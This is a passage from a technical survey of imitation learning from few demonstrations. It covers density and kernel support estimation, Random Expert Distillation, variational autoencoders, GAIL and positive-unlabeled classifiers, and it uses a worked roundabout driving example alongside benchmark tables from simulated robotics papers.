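This rate is very slow when d is large. Halving the typical error takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as many records, which is about 6 times as many in one dimension and 512 times as many for the simulated robot Hopper, whose state and action together have 14 numbers. For Humanoid, with 393 numbers, the factor is about 6 × 10⁵⁹. *The curse of dimensionality* similarly calculates that matching the accuracy 100 records give in one dimension takes about six times as many records in three dimensions and over 600 times as many in eight.

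A density over state-action pairs also combines how common the state is with how likely the expert is to take the action there. Dividing the estimated density of the pair by that of the state estimates the likelihood of the action alone. This estimate is unreliable in states with few records, where the learner most needs help.

### Kernel support estimation

Sometimes it is enough to know whether the expert would ever take an action, regardless of how often. The obvious approach is to estimate the density of the expert's records and keep every point where it exceeds a threshold. A simpler one is to take the union of balls centred on the records. De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012) review both in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* and propose a third, which does not require a density to exist. This matters when records lie on a surface within a larger space. For example, if a car's engine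 speed follows exactly from its road speed and gear, almost every combination of the three is impossible, and there is no finite density on the surface of possible ones.

Their method starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a number that measures how similar two points are and equals 1 when they are identical. Mathematically, the kernel is the inner product of two vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′), in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The vectors of the recorded points span part of that space. To test a new point, the method projects φ(x) onto this part and measures the squared length of what is left over:

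k(x, x) − k_xᵀ K⁺ k_x.

Here k_x lists the similarities between x and each record, K is the matrix of similarities between the records, and K⁺ is its pseudoinverse. A remainder of zero means that x belongs to the estimated support. In practice the method allows a small remainder, and it drops the smallest eigenvalues of K because inverting them would amplify noise.

In the roundabout example, with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) and actions again described by acceleration, the remainder is 0 for A and B, 0.46 for an acceleration halfway between them, and 0.86 for both C and D. Repeating a record adds nothing to the space that the records span, so the eight A records have the same effect as one. This removes C's advantage over D, so the two are tied again.

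The kernel has to be flexible enough to isolate the support. De Vito and colleagues call a kernel separating for a set if, for every point outside the set, it can produce a function that is zero on the set and non-zero at that point. In the plane, a linear kernel can separate a whole line through the origin but not a segment of that line, because a linear function that is zero on the segment is zero on the whole line. De Vito and colleagues prove that the exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ) separates every closed set, while the more popular Gaussian kernel, which squares the distance, does not.

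With a separating kernel and suitable settings, the estimated support converges to the true support as the number of records grows, whatever the shape of the density. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not apply to a set of ten demonstrations.

### Random Expert Distillation

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, replace the kernel calculation with two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. It turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers with no meaning. The second network, f̂, trains on the demonstrations to predict those numbers. For any pair, the score is the squared prediction error

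L(s, a) = ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖².

Training makes the error small on the demonstrated pairs. The error tends to be larger far from them, because the two networks were not trained to match there.

In an idealized case, f̂ is the simplest function in the kernel's space that fits f on the expert's data. Then f̂ is the projection of f, and the difference between them at x depends only on the remainder from the projection test. The difference is zero on the support. Outside it, a single random function might also give zero by chance, so Wang and colleagues average over several outputs. If the random functions also vary equally in all directions of the space, the average squared difference equals the projection test's score.

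Neural networks do not come with this guarantee. A powerful enough training procedure could recover f everywhere, which would make L zero for every pair, although ordinary gradient training did not do so in their experiments. (Wang and colleagues also call the exponential kernel "Gaussian", so anyone implementing the original test should check which formula the code uses.)

They turn the score into a reward,

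r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)),

and choose σ so that most demonstrated pairs earn close to 1. With σ = 10, for example, an error of 0.01 earns 0.90 and an error of 0.5 earns 0.007. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy with a high total reward. The reward comes from fixed records, but this last step is online, with up to five million steps in the simulator. An offline learner could use the scores but not this way of training the policy.

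Wang and colleagues first tried a small problem in which the state is a number between −1 and 1 and the expert chooses its sign. Their method learned the expert's policy from as few as five pairs. They then used four expert trajectories for each of five simulated robots. The table compares their method's average returns with those of two others. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier. The other method uses an autoencoder, a single network that learns to reproduce its input and whose error can serve as L.

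| Robot | GAIL | Random Expert Distillation | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 | 3,478 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 | 3,381 ± 102 |
| Reacher | −32 ± 40 | −10 ± 5 | −11 ± 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 | 4,098 ± 118 |
| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 | 3,779 ± 423 |

The fixed reward gave much steadier results than GAIL on most robots, though it did clearly worse on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah and Ant, both support-based methods had to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration.

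In a driving test, the learner had one human demonstration of driving down a straight track with obstacles in random lanes. All methods started from a cloned policy. On average over five runs, the cloned policy alone covered 14% of the track before a collision, GAIL 11%, the autoencoder 58% and Random Expert Distillation 64%. The autoencoder and Random Expert Distillation, which both estimate the expert's support, each completed the track in their best run. Both gave rewards near zero to collisions and near-collisions, which resemble nothing in the demonstration. They also penalized drives that ended far from the estimated support.

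A stochastic expert causes a different problem. If the expert sometimes takes each action, the support is the whole state-action space, and with unlimited data the reward is the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues reply that with unlimited data behaviour cloning would succeed anyway. But the problem begins well before the reward is uniform. In the roundabout, a perfect estimate of the expert's support would give A, B and D equal reward, so a policy that always takes D would earn the maximum and never enter the roundabout.

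### Variational autoencoders

Restoring the difference between common and rare actions requires a density, and in high dimensions that usually means a neural network. One option is the variational autoencoder. It assumes that a hidden variable z, with a known distribution p(z), helps to determine the action:

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | z, s) p(z) dz.

The hidden variable lets the model represent an expert with several distinct ways of acting. For example, the roundabout expert might be in a hurry on half of all drives, taking A with probability 0.9 on those drives and 0.5 on the rest, which averages to 0.7.

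With a neural network and many hidden variables, nobody can calculate the integral exactly. The model therefore includes a second network, q(z | a, s), which guesses the hidden variable from the action. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over its guesses:

log p(a | s) = log E_q[p(a, z | s) / q(z | a, s)].

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

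log p(a | s) ≥ E_q[log p(a | z, s)] − KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z)).

Training maximizes the right-hand side, which is called the evidence lower bound. Its first term is high when values of z drawn from q make the action likely. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p(z). The gap between the two sides is the divergence between q and the true distribution of z given the action and state, so the bound is exact only if these two distributions match.

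Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the gap by importance sampling. They draw M guesses z₁ to z_M from q and calculate

log (1/M) Σ p(a, zₘ | s) / q(zₘ | a, s), for m = 1 to M.

On average this is still a lower bound, and it gets closer to the true value as M increases. In the roundabout example, suppose q ignores the action and guesses "in a hurry" half the time. The ordinary bound, with M = 1, corresponds to a probability of 0.671 for A. With M = 2 this rises to 0.685, and the limit is the true value, 0.7.

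Wu and colleagues found that more guesses did not improve their policies, so they used M = 1 for training. They were estimating the policy behind a large offline data set to keep a reinforcement learner from choosing actions absent from it, and some error in the density did no visible harm. Such error may matter more in imitation. The gap between the bound and the true density differs from action to action, so a learner that ranks actions by the bound may put them in the wrong order.

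Replacing the autoencoder with a single bell curve made results worse, especially on data that mixed expert and weaker behaviour. A single bell curve fitted to two distinct ways of acting peaks between them, where there may be no records. Wu and colleagues also name the accuracy of the density estimate as a limitation of their method.

Later work has tried to improve on the variational bound. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a flow model, which turns random noise into actions through reversible steps, so the fitted model's density can be computed exactly. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports considerable errors from variational autoencoders and uses a diffusion model instead. Its method needs a more accurate density estimate because it applies a fixed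 penalty below a density threshold and none above it, so a small error near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) still uses the variational bound to estimate the support of the data when fine-tuning a language model for online review management.

A flow model computes its own density exactly, but that density may differ from the expert's. Trained on ten demonstrations, the model has only A and B to learn from, so the densities it assigns to C and D depend on how the network extrapolates.

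### Neural Density Imitation

Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, use an estimated density as a reward and correct for what goes wrong if it is the only one. They start from the divergence between the learner's occupancy d_π and the expert's, d_E:

−KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = E_π[log d_E(s, a)] + H(d_π).

The first term rewards pairs that are common in the expert's behaviour. The second, the entropy of the learner's occupancy, rewards variety. At the roundabout, the first term alone would favour always taking A, which scores log 0.7 = −0.36. Copying the expert's mixture scores −0.80 on this term because it includes the less common actions, but the mixture's entropy of 0.80 brings its total to 0, the highest possible. Always taking D, which did well under the support reward, scores −2.30.

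Kim and colleagues' method, Neural Density Imitation, first fits a density model to the demonstrations. It then trains a policy online, with log density as the reward and a bonus based on a lower bound on the entropy. They tried two kinds of density model. An autoregressive model predicts each number in the state-action pair from the ones before it. An energy-based model learns the log density up to an unknown constant. Leaving the constant unknown makes the model easier to fit in high dimensions and does not change which policy is best.

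The table gives average returns with one demonstration per robot.

| Robot | Cloning | Random Expert Distillation | GAIL | Neural Density, autoregressive | Neural Density, energy-based | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,432 | 448 | 3,261 | 3,288 | 3,458 | 3,567 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,674 | 383 | 3,017 | 4,119 | 4,511 | 4,142 |
| Walker | 1,691 | 309 | 3,957 | 4,518 | 5,061 | 5,006 |
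| Ant | 1,425 | 910 | 2,299 | 555 | 4,293 | 4,362 |
| Humanoid | 353 | 242 | 204 | 6,088 | 5,305 | 5,417 |

Random Expert Distillation did worse than cloning on every robot. Kim and colleagues didn't start it from a cloned policy, since the other methods had none, so the comparison shows how much it relies on that starting point. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) also found that Random Expert Distillation performs worse when expert data are sparse.

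The energy-based model came close to the expert or exceeded it on all five robots, even Humanoid with its 393 numbers. One trajectory contains many records, and a neural network can exploit structure that a sum of identical bumps cannot, which helps explain why the model succeeded where kernel theory would suggest little hope. The autoregressive model failed on Ant because it estimated high density in some regions that did not correspond to the expert's behaviour, and the policy learned to go there. Reinforcement learning tends to find such false peaks because it searches for high rewards.

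A high return also doesn't prove close imitation. When Kim and colleagues kept only the part of the bonus that encourages varied actions, HalfCheetah's return rose from 4,511 to 5,658, well above the expert's, because the robot was running faster than the expert. Its policy's divergence from the expert's roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.35, on a scale where a random policy scores 1.

### Estimating the learner's own distribution as well

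A reward based on distance from the demonstrations gives little guidance to a learner that starts far away. If exp(−σL) is close to zero for everything the learner tries, no attempt looks better than another. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, address this with a second predictor that trains on the learner's own recent behaviour. In their experiments the reward is

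R = σ(0.8 × (−b_expert) + 0.2 × b_learner),

where b measures how unfamiliar a pair is to each predictor. The learner gains by approaching the expert's data and, to a lesser extent, by trying things it has not done before. As it gets closer to the expert, the first term takes over.

The measure b combines the prediction error with an estimate of how often a pair has occurred. Both predictors share five random target networks instead of one. Each time a pair comes up in training, the predictor gets the output of one target, chosen at random. After n occurrences the best prediction is the average of n such outputs, and its variance is 1/n of that of a single output. For each output, the expression

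(f̂² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

therefore has an expected value of 1/n, where f̂ is the prediction, μ the mean of the five targets and B the mean of their squares. Rare and common pairs get different scores even when the prediction error alone would not separate them well.

Li, Huang and Su apply all this to a compressed description of the state, which a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) learns during training. On six robot-arm tasks with 100 expert trajectories each, their method succeeded in 93% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for cloning. Most of their experiments used 100 to 500 trajectories, but on two tasks the method matched the expert with five. When they trained the reward on raw observations instead of the compressed description, the method failed completely in the high-dimensional case, where the body is complex.

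This is still online learning, and an offline learner has no fresh behaviour of its own to compare with the expert's.

### When a rare action is the right one

Methods that reward high density treat low density as evidence against an action, but an expert action can have low density because the situation is uncommon. Suppose a cyclist is on the roundabout in one drive out of ten, and the expert always waits for the cyclist. The state-action pair "cyclist, wait" then has a probability of 0.1, while "no cyclist, A" has 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A threshold of 0.15 on the density of pairs would discard the only correct response to a cyclist. Conditioning on the state fixes this case, since the probability of waiting given a cyclist is 1. It does not help with D, which is rare even in its own state.

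Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, turn the usual rule around and give rare expert actions more weight. Their learner has to stop at red lights and set off at green ones. Most of the recorded time is spent driving straight at a steady speed, so ordinary cloning has few examples of the moments that matter. They estimate the density ĝ of each recorded action, meaning its combination of steering and acceleration, with a Gaussian kernel, and weight each record by

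wᵢ = 1 / ĝ(aᵢ).

The rarest action in their example route is the short, strong acceleration after a light turns green, so it gets the highest weight.

A program with access to a detailed path drove ten routes in a simulated town, producing 21,287 records from about 36 minutes of driving. Antonelo and colleagues trained their network on eight of these routes. Its inputs were the car's speed, its previous actions and a simplified view from above, with the road, the desired route and recent traffic lights marked. The towns had no pedestrians or other vehicles. The driving score in the table is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

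| Town and method | Driving score | Route completed | Red-light violations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, ordinary cloning | 81% | 83% | 0.39 |
| Training town, weighted cloning | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| New town, ordinary cloning | 34% | 53% | 3.08 |
| New town, weighted cloning | 98% | 100% | 0 |

These are large gains from a small change to the loss, especially in the new town, but two features of the study made the change safe. All the data came from an expert, so a rare action was unlikely to be a mistake. The expert was also deterministic, and when each state has only one correct action, the weights change how much each example counts in training but not which action is correct.

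The weights distort the policy when the expert varies its actions in the same state, as the roundabout expert does. With counts as the density, each of the eight A records gets a weight of 1/0.8 and each of the two B records gets 1/0.2. Both actions then have a total weight of 10, so the cloned policy takes each with probability 0.5, although the expert takes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2. The probability of D remains zero because there is no D record to weight.

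Antonelo and colleagues' rule could be dangerous on data of mixed quality. If the learner pooled the demonstrations with the auxiliary data and only one record showed C, that record would get as much weight as all 38 A records combined.

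## Training a classifier to tell expert data from the rest

The learner can compare the ten roundabout demonstrations with the auxiliary data by training a classifier, often called a discriminator, to predict which of the two data sets a state-action pair came from. It then uses the classifier's output as a score. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain that this is attractive for camera images because modelling how likely an image is remains very hard, whereas a classifier only has to find where two sets of images differ.

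### What the best classifier computes

Let p_E(s, a) be the density of a pair in the demonstrations and p_U(s, a) its density in the auxiliary data, where U stands for unlabeled. The classifier's output d(s, a) lies between 0 and 1. (Earlier formulas used d for occupancy.) Training pushes the output towards 1 on demonstrations and towards 0 on auxiliary records by minimizing

E_E[−log d(s, a)] + E_U[−log(1 − d(s, a))].

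Each E is an average over one data set, so the two sets count equally whatever their sizes. At a single pair the loss is

−p_E log d − p_U log(1 − d),

and its derivative, −p_E/d + p_U/(1 − d), is zero when

d = p_E / (p_E + p_U).

Dividing d by 1 − d gives the density ratio,

d / (1 − d) = p_E / p_U,

so the learner gets the ratio without estimating either density.

| Action | p_E | p_U | d, data sets weighted equally | Density ratio | d, records weighted equally |
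|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 2.67 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the classifier's output when the learner pools the 110 records and counts each one once. The output is 8/38 for A and 2/12 for B. A threshold of one half then rejects all 110 records, including the ten demonstrations and the 40 auxiliary records that came from the expert. The problem doesn't show in the classifier's accuracy, which is 91% because it labels all 100 auxiliary records correctly. The density ratio can still be recovered by multiplying d/(1 − d) by 10, since that value is ten times too small for every action.

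The ratio for an action depends on what else is in the auxiliary data. Another 100 records of C would double the ratios for A and B, even though neither action would be more typical of the expert.

D still gets the same score as C. The auxiliary data show that drivers sometimes wait for the next gap, but not that the expert does.

### The adversarial game

The best-known use of such a classifier is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the online method that served as a comparison for Random Expert Distillation. In GAIL the second class is the learner's own behaviour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, look for a policy π and a classifier d that solve

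min over π, max over d: E_E[log d(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − d(s, a))] − λH(π).

Here E_π is an average over the pairs that the policy visits, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which λ can weight to encourage randomness. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their classifier D equals 1 − d.)

Training repeats three steps. The policy acts in the simulator, one update trains the classifier to better separate the new trajectories from the demonstrations, and one reinforcement learning update trains the policy with −log(1 − d) as its reward. Ho and Ermon limit the size of each policy update so that noise in the policy gradient, the estimated direction of improvement, does not change the policy too much.

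If the classifier is at its optimum, p_E/(p_E + p_π), the first two terms of the objective become

KL(p_E ‖ m) + KL(p_π ‖ m) − log 4,

where m is the average of the two densities. The sum of the two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a factor that depends on the convention. It is zero only when the learner's occupancy matches the expert's, and the classifier then outputs one half wherever the expert goes.

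Suppose the learner at the roundabout starts by choosing the four actions equally often. The best classifier outputs 0.76 for A and 0.44 for B, which gives rewards of 1.44 and 0.59, while C and D get zero. If the learner then always takes A, the best classifier's reward for A falls to 0.59 and its reward for B grows without limit. The changing reward therefore pushes the learner towards the demonstrated mixture of 80% A and 20% B, which a fixed support reward does not do.

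The learner still never takes D. As Ho and Ermon note, exact matching would make a policy avoid every pair missing from the demonstrations, simply for lack of data. This is one reason they use neural networks, which can generalize, for both the policy and the classifier.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the simulated robots, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with nearly every data set size. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every size, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the method did.

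The short demonstrations made the task harder for cloning. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that cloning is competitive with adversarial methods when both have full trajectories. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as reinforcement learning took to train the expert from the true reward, so it cannot be used where the learner cannot practise.

### Fixed auxiliary data as the second class

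The offline version keeps the classifier but removes the adversarial game between it and the policy. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same loss as GAIL but takes the second class from a fixed auxiliary data set. The classifier can then train like any other, without the policy having to act. Its output measures how the demonstrations differ from the auxiliary data, rather than how the learner differs from the expert.

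This creates false negatives. In GAIL, the learner's early behaviour is close to random, so labelling it non-expert is usually correct. The auxiliary data, however, contain expert behaviour from the start, which is wrongly labelled non-expert. At the roundabout, this affects 40 of the 100 records in the second class.

The damage is limited when the learner can list the actions. Action A appears in both data sets, so no classifier can output 1 for its demonstrated records and 0 for its auxiliary ones. With continuous states and actions, hardly any two records are identical, and a large enough network can memorize which set each one belongs to. Xu and colleagues point out that minimizing the loss then drives the output to 1 on every demonstration and to 0 on every auxiliary record. These scores are useless for finding good auxiliary data because an expert's drive there gets the same score as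 a novice's.

### The positive-unlabeled correction

Positive-unlabeled learning deals with this situation: some records are known positives, and the rest are an unlabeled mixture. Let η be the expert's share of the auxiliary data, and p_N the density of the non-expert part. Then

p_U = η p_E + (1 − η) p_N.

With labels for everything, the learner would minimize

η E_E[−log d] + (1 − η) E_N[−log(1 − d)].

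It has no labeled non-expert records from which to calculate the second average. But the first equation implies that (1 − η) p_N = p_U − η p_E, so

(1 − η) E_N[−log(1 − d)] = E_U[−log(1 − d)] − η E_E[−log(1 − d)].

In words, the learner treats all the auxiliary records as non-expert and then subtracts the part of that loss that the hidden expert records contribute, which it estimates from the demonstrations. Substituting this gives a loss that uses only the two available data sets:

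η E_E[−log d] + E_U[−log(1 − d)] − η E_E[−log(1 − d)].

Setting the derivative at a single pair to zero, as before, gives

d = η p_E / p_U.

This is the probability that an auxiliary record of that pair came from the expert. The true values for the roundabout use the expert's real probabilities and a share of 0.4. The other columns use the ten demonstrations with different assumed shares.

| Action | True value | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 |
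|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct share of 0.4, the estimate for A is 0.32/0.30, or 1.07, which is too large to be a probability. This happens because the demonstrations contain eight A records, when seven would be typical. At that rate, the auxiliary data would contain 32 expert A records, but they contain only 30 A records in total, so the estimated number of non-expert A records is −2.

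A classifier whose output stays below 1 cannot reach this value, but training will keep pushing its output at A toward 1. The loss at A is −0.32 log d + 0.02 log(1 − d), which falls without limit as d approaches 1 because of the second term.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, show that flexible models make this worse, because they can push the output towards 1 on exactly the records where the estimate is negative. Their remedy uses the fact that the true loss on non-expert records is never negative:

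η E_E[−log d] + max{0, E_U[−log(1 − d)] − η E_E[−log(1 − d)]}.

During training, whenever the difference inside the braces falls too far below zero on a batch of records, the algorithm takes a step to raise it.

One experiment used handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class. The training data had 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. When a flexible network was trained with the uncorrected loss, its training loss fell below zero, and by the end of training it made more errors on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits. The non-negative version ended with the fewest errors of the three.

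The floor of zero applies to the total over all records, so it does not guarantee a sensible score for each action. In the roundabout example, the loss reaches its minimum as d approaches 1 for both A and B, although B should stay at 0.8. At that point the loss no longer determines the scores of C and D. Clipping each estimate at 1 would give A, B, C and D better scores of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, but this only works when the learner can list and count the actions.

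*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also starts from these two estimators and aims for a non-negative loss that can handle imbalanced classes and hidden positives that are hard to separate from negatives.

### Where the expert share comes from

If the learner applies a threshold, the choice of η strongly affects which records it keeps. With a threshold of one half, the learner keeps the auxiliary A records and rejects the B records if η, the assumed share, is 0.2, but keeps both if η is 0.4. Kiryo and colleagues assume that the share is known and point to methods for estimating it.

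The records may only provide an upper limit on η. Since p_N cannot be negative, η cannot exceed p_U/p_E for any pair. With the expert's true probabilities, A sets the tightest limit, 0.3/0.7 or about 0.43. A share of 0.2 would fit the data equally well if the other drivers took A and B more often. With only ten demonstrations, even the limit is unreliable, since it comes out at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, below the true share.

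Someone who can recognize expert driving could check a random sample instead. With 50 records, the standard error of the estimated share would be about 0.07. But this also produces about 30 labeled non-expert records, which may be worth more than the estimate. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, for models that are not too flexible, positive-unlabeled learning has the better error bound when

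η/√n_E + 1/√n_U < (1 − η)/√n_N,

where n_E, n_U and n_N are the numbers of expert, unlabeled and labeled non-expert records. With 10 demonstrations, 100 auxiliary records and a share of 0.4, this holds for up to seven labeled non-expert records. With 30, the bound favours ordinary classification.

When the learner can estimate the densities well, the correction does not change how actions are ranked, because both p_E/(p_E + p_U) and η p_E/p_U rise with the density ratio. The correction does give the score a clear meaning, and it makes flexible networks less likely to reject every auxiliary record.

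No value of η raises D above zero, either. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes a broader version of this objection. If good auxiliary data lie outside the expert's distribution, weights based on that distribution will be small for nearly all of them, and the learner will rely mostly on its few demonstrations. The paper's method trains the classifier to rank actions by how much better they are than the alternatives.

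### Treating the learner's own behaviour as unlabeled

GAIL has a false-negative problem too, but it appears later in training. As the policy improves, more of its attempts succeed, and the classifier still has to call them all non-expert. Xu and Denil argue that it may then separate the two classes by irrelevant features of the images. They treat the learner's behaviour as a mixture of successes and failures and train the classifier with the non-negative loss. (When they write that loss out with logarithms, the expert and learner terms change places, so the general formula is the safer one to implement.)

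The experiments compared the methods on a simulated two-legged walker and on two tasks for a simulated robot arm, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking one cube on another. The classifier took camera images as input. The expert data consisted of 50 trajectories for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without extra regularization failed from the start, while the positive-unlabeled version came close to the expert and learned faster than a heavily regularized GAIL. On stacking, the positive-unlabeled version fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

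A test on held-out demonstrations shows that GAIL went wrong because its classifier memorized the training examples. During training on the lifting task, the classifier continued to accept the expert demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The positive-unlabeled classifier accepted all the demonstrations in both groups, and both classifiers rejected held-out failures. This check takes little compute and also works in offline learning if a few demonstrations are set aside, though when there are only ten, each one removed from training is a significant loss.

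A low η made the classifier reject everything, a high η made it accept everything, and 0.5 worked best on lifting. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the true share should rise as the policy improves, but they keep η fixed and choose it by trial. By the end of training, the classifier accepted a share of the learner's behaviour close to η. This is the expected effect of the loss, so the share is not independent evidence of how often the learner succeeds. Xu and Denil also note that the loss pushes the classifier to accept a certain proportion of the unlabeled data but does not determine which records. That depends on how the network generalizes.

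The same loss can train a classifier to identify states where a learned reward is reliable. Xu and Denil train a reward model on annotated states, then use those states as positives and the learner's states as unlabeled data for the classifier. They set the reward to zero wherever the classifier's output is 0.5 or less. On a lifting task, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Without the classifier, the learner found states where the model overestimated the reward, such as those after it had dropped the object and moved the gripper out of the camera's view.

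*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the positive-unlabeled loss to fixed data, where the share at least stays constant. It learns a reward from the classifier and then uses offline reinforcement learning. It sets η to 0.5 throughout. In the roundabout example, that value would give 1.33 for A and 1 for B, so both would be classed as certainly expert.

### The policy's log-probability as an input

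Xu and colleagues also use the positive-unlabeled loss, in its original form without the floor at zero. Their method, Discriminator-Weighted Behavioural Cloning, adds one input to the classifier, the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action:

d = d(s, a, log π(a | s)).

The policy and the classifier train in alternation, and the classifier's output determines the weights for cloning.

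Giving the classifier the policy's log-probability as an extra input can help when the state and action are not enough to identify expert data. Suppose the demonstrations contain only the last part of each drive, while the auxiliary data contain the first part of some expert drives and of many novice drives. All the auxiliary states look alike, and none looks like a state in the demonstrations. A classifier given only the state and action can easily reject the expert's auxiliary records along with the novices'. If the policy already gives expert actions a high probability in those states, its log-probability can separate the two.

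That condition matters because the policy learns from the same records and has no independent knowledge of the expert, so the method can reinforce the policy's early mistakes as well as its early successes. At the roundabout, a policy cloned from the ten demonstrations gives D a probability of zero, so the extra input would count against D.

The input usually helped in practice. An earlier draft of the paper, *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022), compares the method with and without it. Over 32 combinations of simulated task and data set, the return was higher with the input in 26, lower in four and the same in two. The largest gains were on the four-legged Ant, where the average return over five data sets rose from 1,369 to 2,177. On HalfCheetah the difference was never more than 3%. Each result is an average of five training runs, but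 the draft gives no standard deviations, so some of the small differences may be noise.

Xu and colleagues clip the classifier's output to between 0.1 and 0.9, because the cloning weights involve 1/d and 1/(1 − d), which would otherwise grow without limit. In the roundabout example, clipping would lower A from 1.07 to 0.9 and raise both C and D from 0 to 0.1. This keeps the impossible estimate for A from dominating, but it also gives C a small positive score.

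The extra input also lets the trained classifier score other policies. One feeds it the demonstrated pairs along with the log-probabilities that a policy assigns to them, then averages the outputs. Xu and colleagues scored nine policies on each task (Hopper, Walker2d and pen-twirling) and found that the scores put almost every pair of policies in the right order. Such a ranking is valuable offline, where nobody can try the policies out. However, the test covered only three training methods, including their own, and the score uses only states the expert visited, so it may not reveal that a policy fails after drifting away from them.

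### Multiplying the classifier's reward by a support score

A GAIL classifier can be unreliable far from the demonstrations, where it has little expert data to compare with. Random Expert Distillation has a fixed reward that is close to zero in such places, but it copes badly with sparse data. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* multiplies the two:

r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)) × d(s, a),

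where L is the prediction error from Random Expert Distillation. The classifier's part changes as the learner improves and encourages it to explore, while the support score cancels the reward for pairs that resemble nothing in the demonstrations.

The paper proves that, outside the expert's support, the product shrinks with more data at least as quickly as the faster of its two parts. A sum would shrink only as fast as the slower part, and it did noticeably worse in preliminary experiments. The proof assumes convergence rates for both parts, but no such rate is known for GAIL.

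The experiments used only every 20th state-action pair from each demonstration. Four trajectories of 1,000 steps therefore give about 200 pairs; Humanoid had 80 trajectories. The table gives average returns. Like the combined method, "Bounded GAIL" uses d as the reward instead of −log(1 − d).

| Robot | Cloning | Random Expert Distillation | GAIL | Bounded GAIL | Combined | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
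| Hopper | 312 | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
| Reacher | −8.8 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,892 | −0.2 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 248 | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
| Ant | 1,752 | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 539 | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 | 10,413 |

The combined method has the highest return on every robot except Hopper, but much of the improvement comes from the bounded reward. On Ant, the bounded reward adds 2,400 points over GAIL, and the support score adds another 763. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the support score makes little difference to the average.

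The support score's clearest benefit is consistency. Over 50 test runs on Humanoid, the standard deviation of the return was 52 with the score and 1,859 without it, because bounded GAIL occasionally crashed. These figures cover only the best of five trained policies for each method, so they leave out failures in training. For example, two of GAIL's five Humanoid training runs settled on poor policies.

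The support score also reduces a bias in adversarial rewards. Since d is never negative, a learner can sometimes earn more by prolonging a task than by finishing it. The paper tests this with ten human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. When the game ended after a crash or a landing, GAIL and the combined method both matched the human's score of about 254. When it continued until a time limit, the combined method still scored 257, while GAIL sometimes hovered over the landing site. The two versions of GAIL scored 170 and −69, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version got which score. The combined method also alternated between hovering and landing during training, so it only partly solves the problem.

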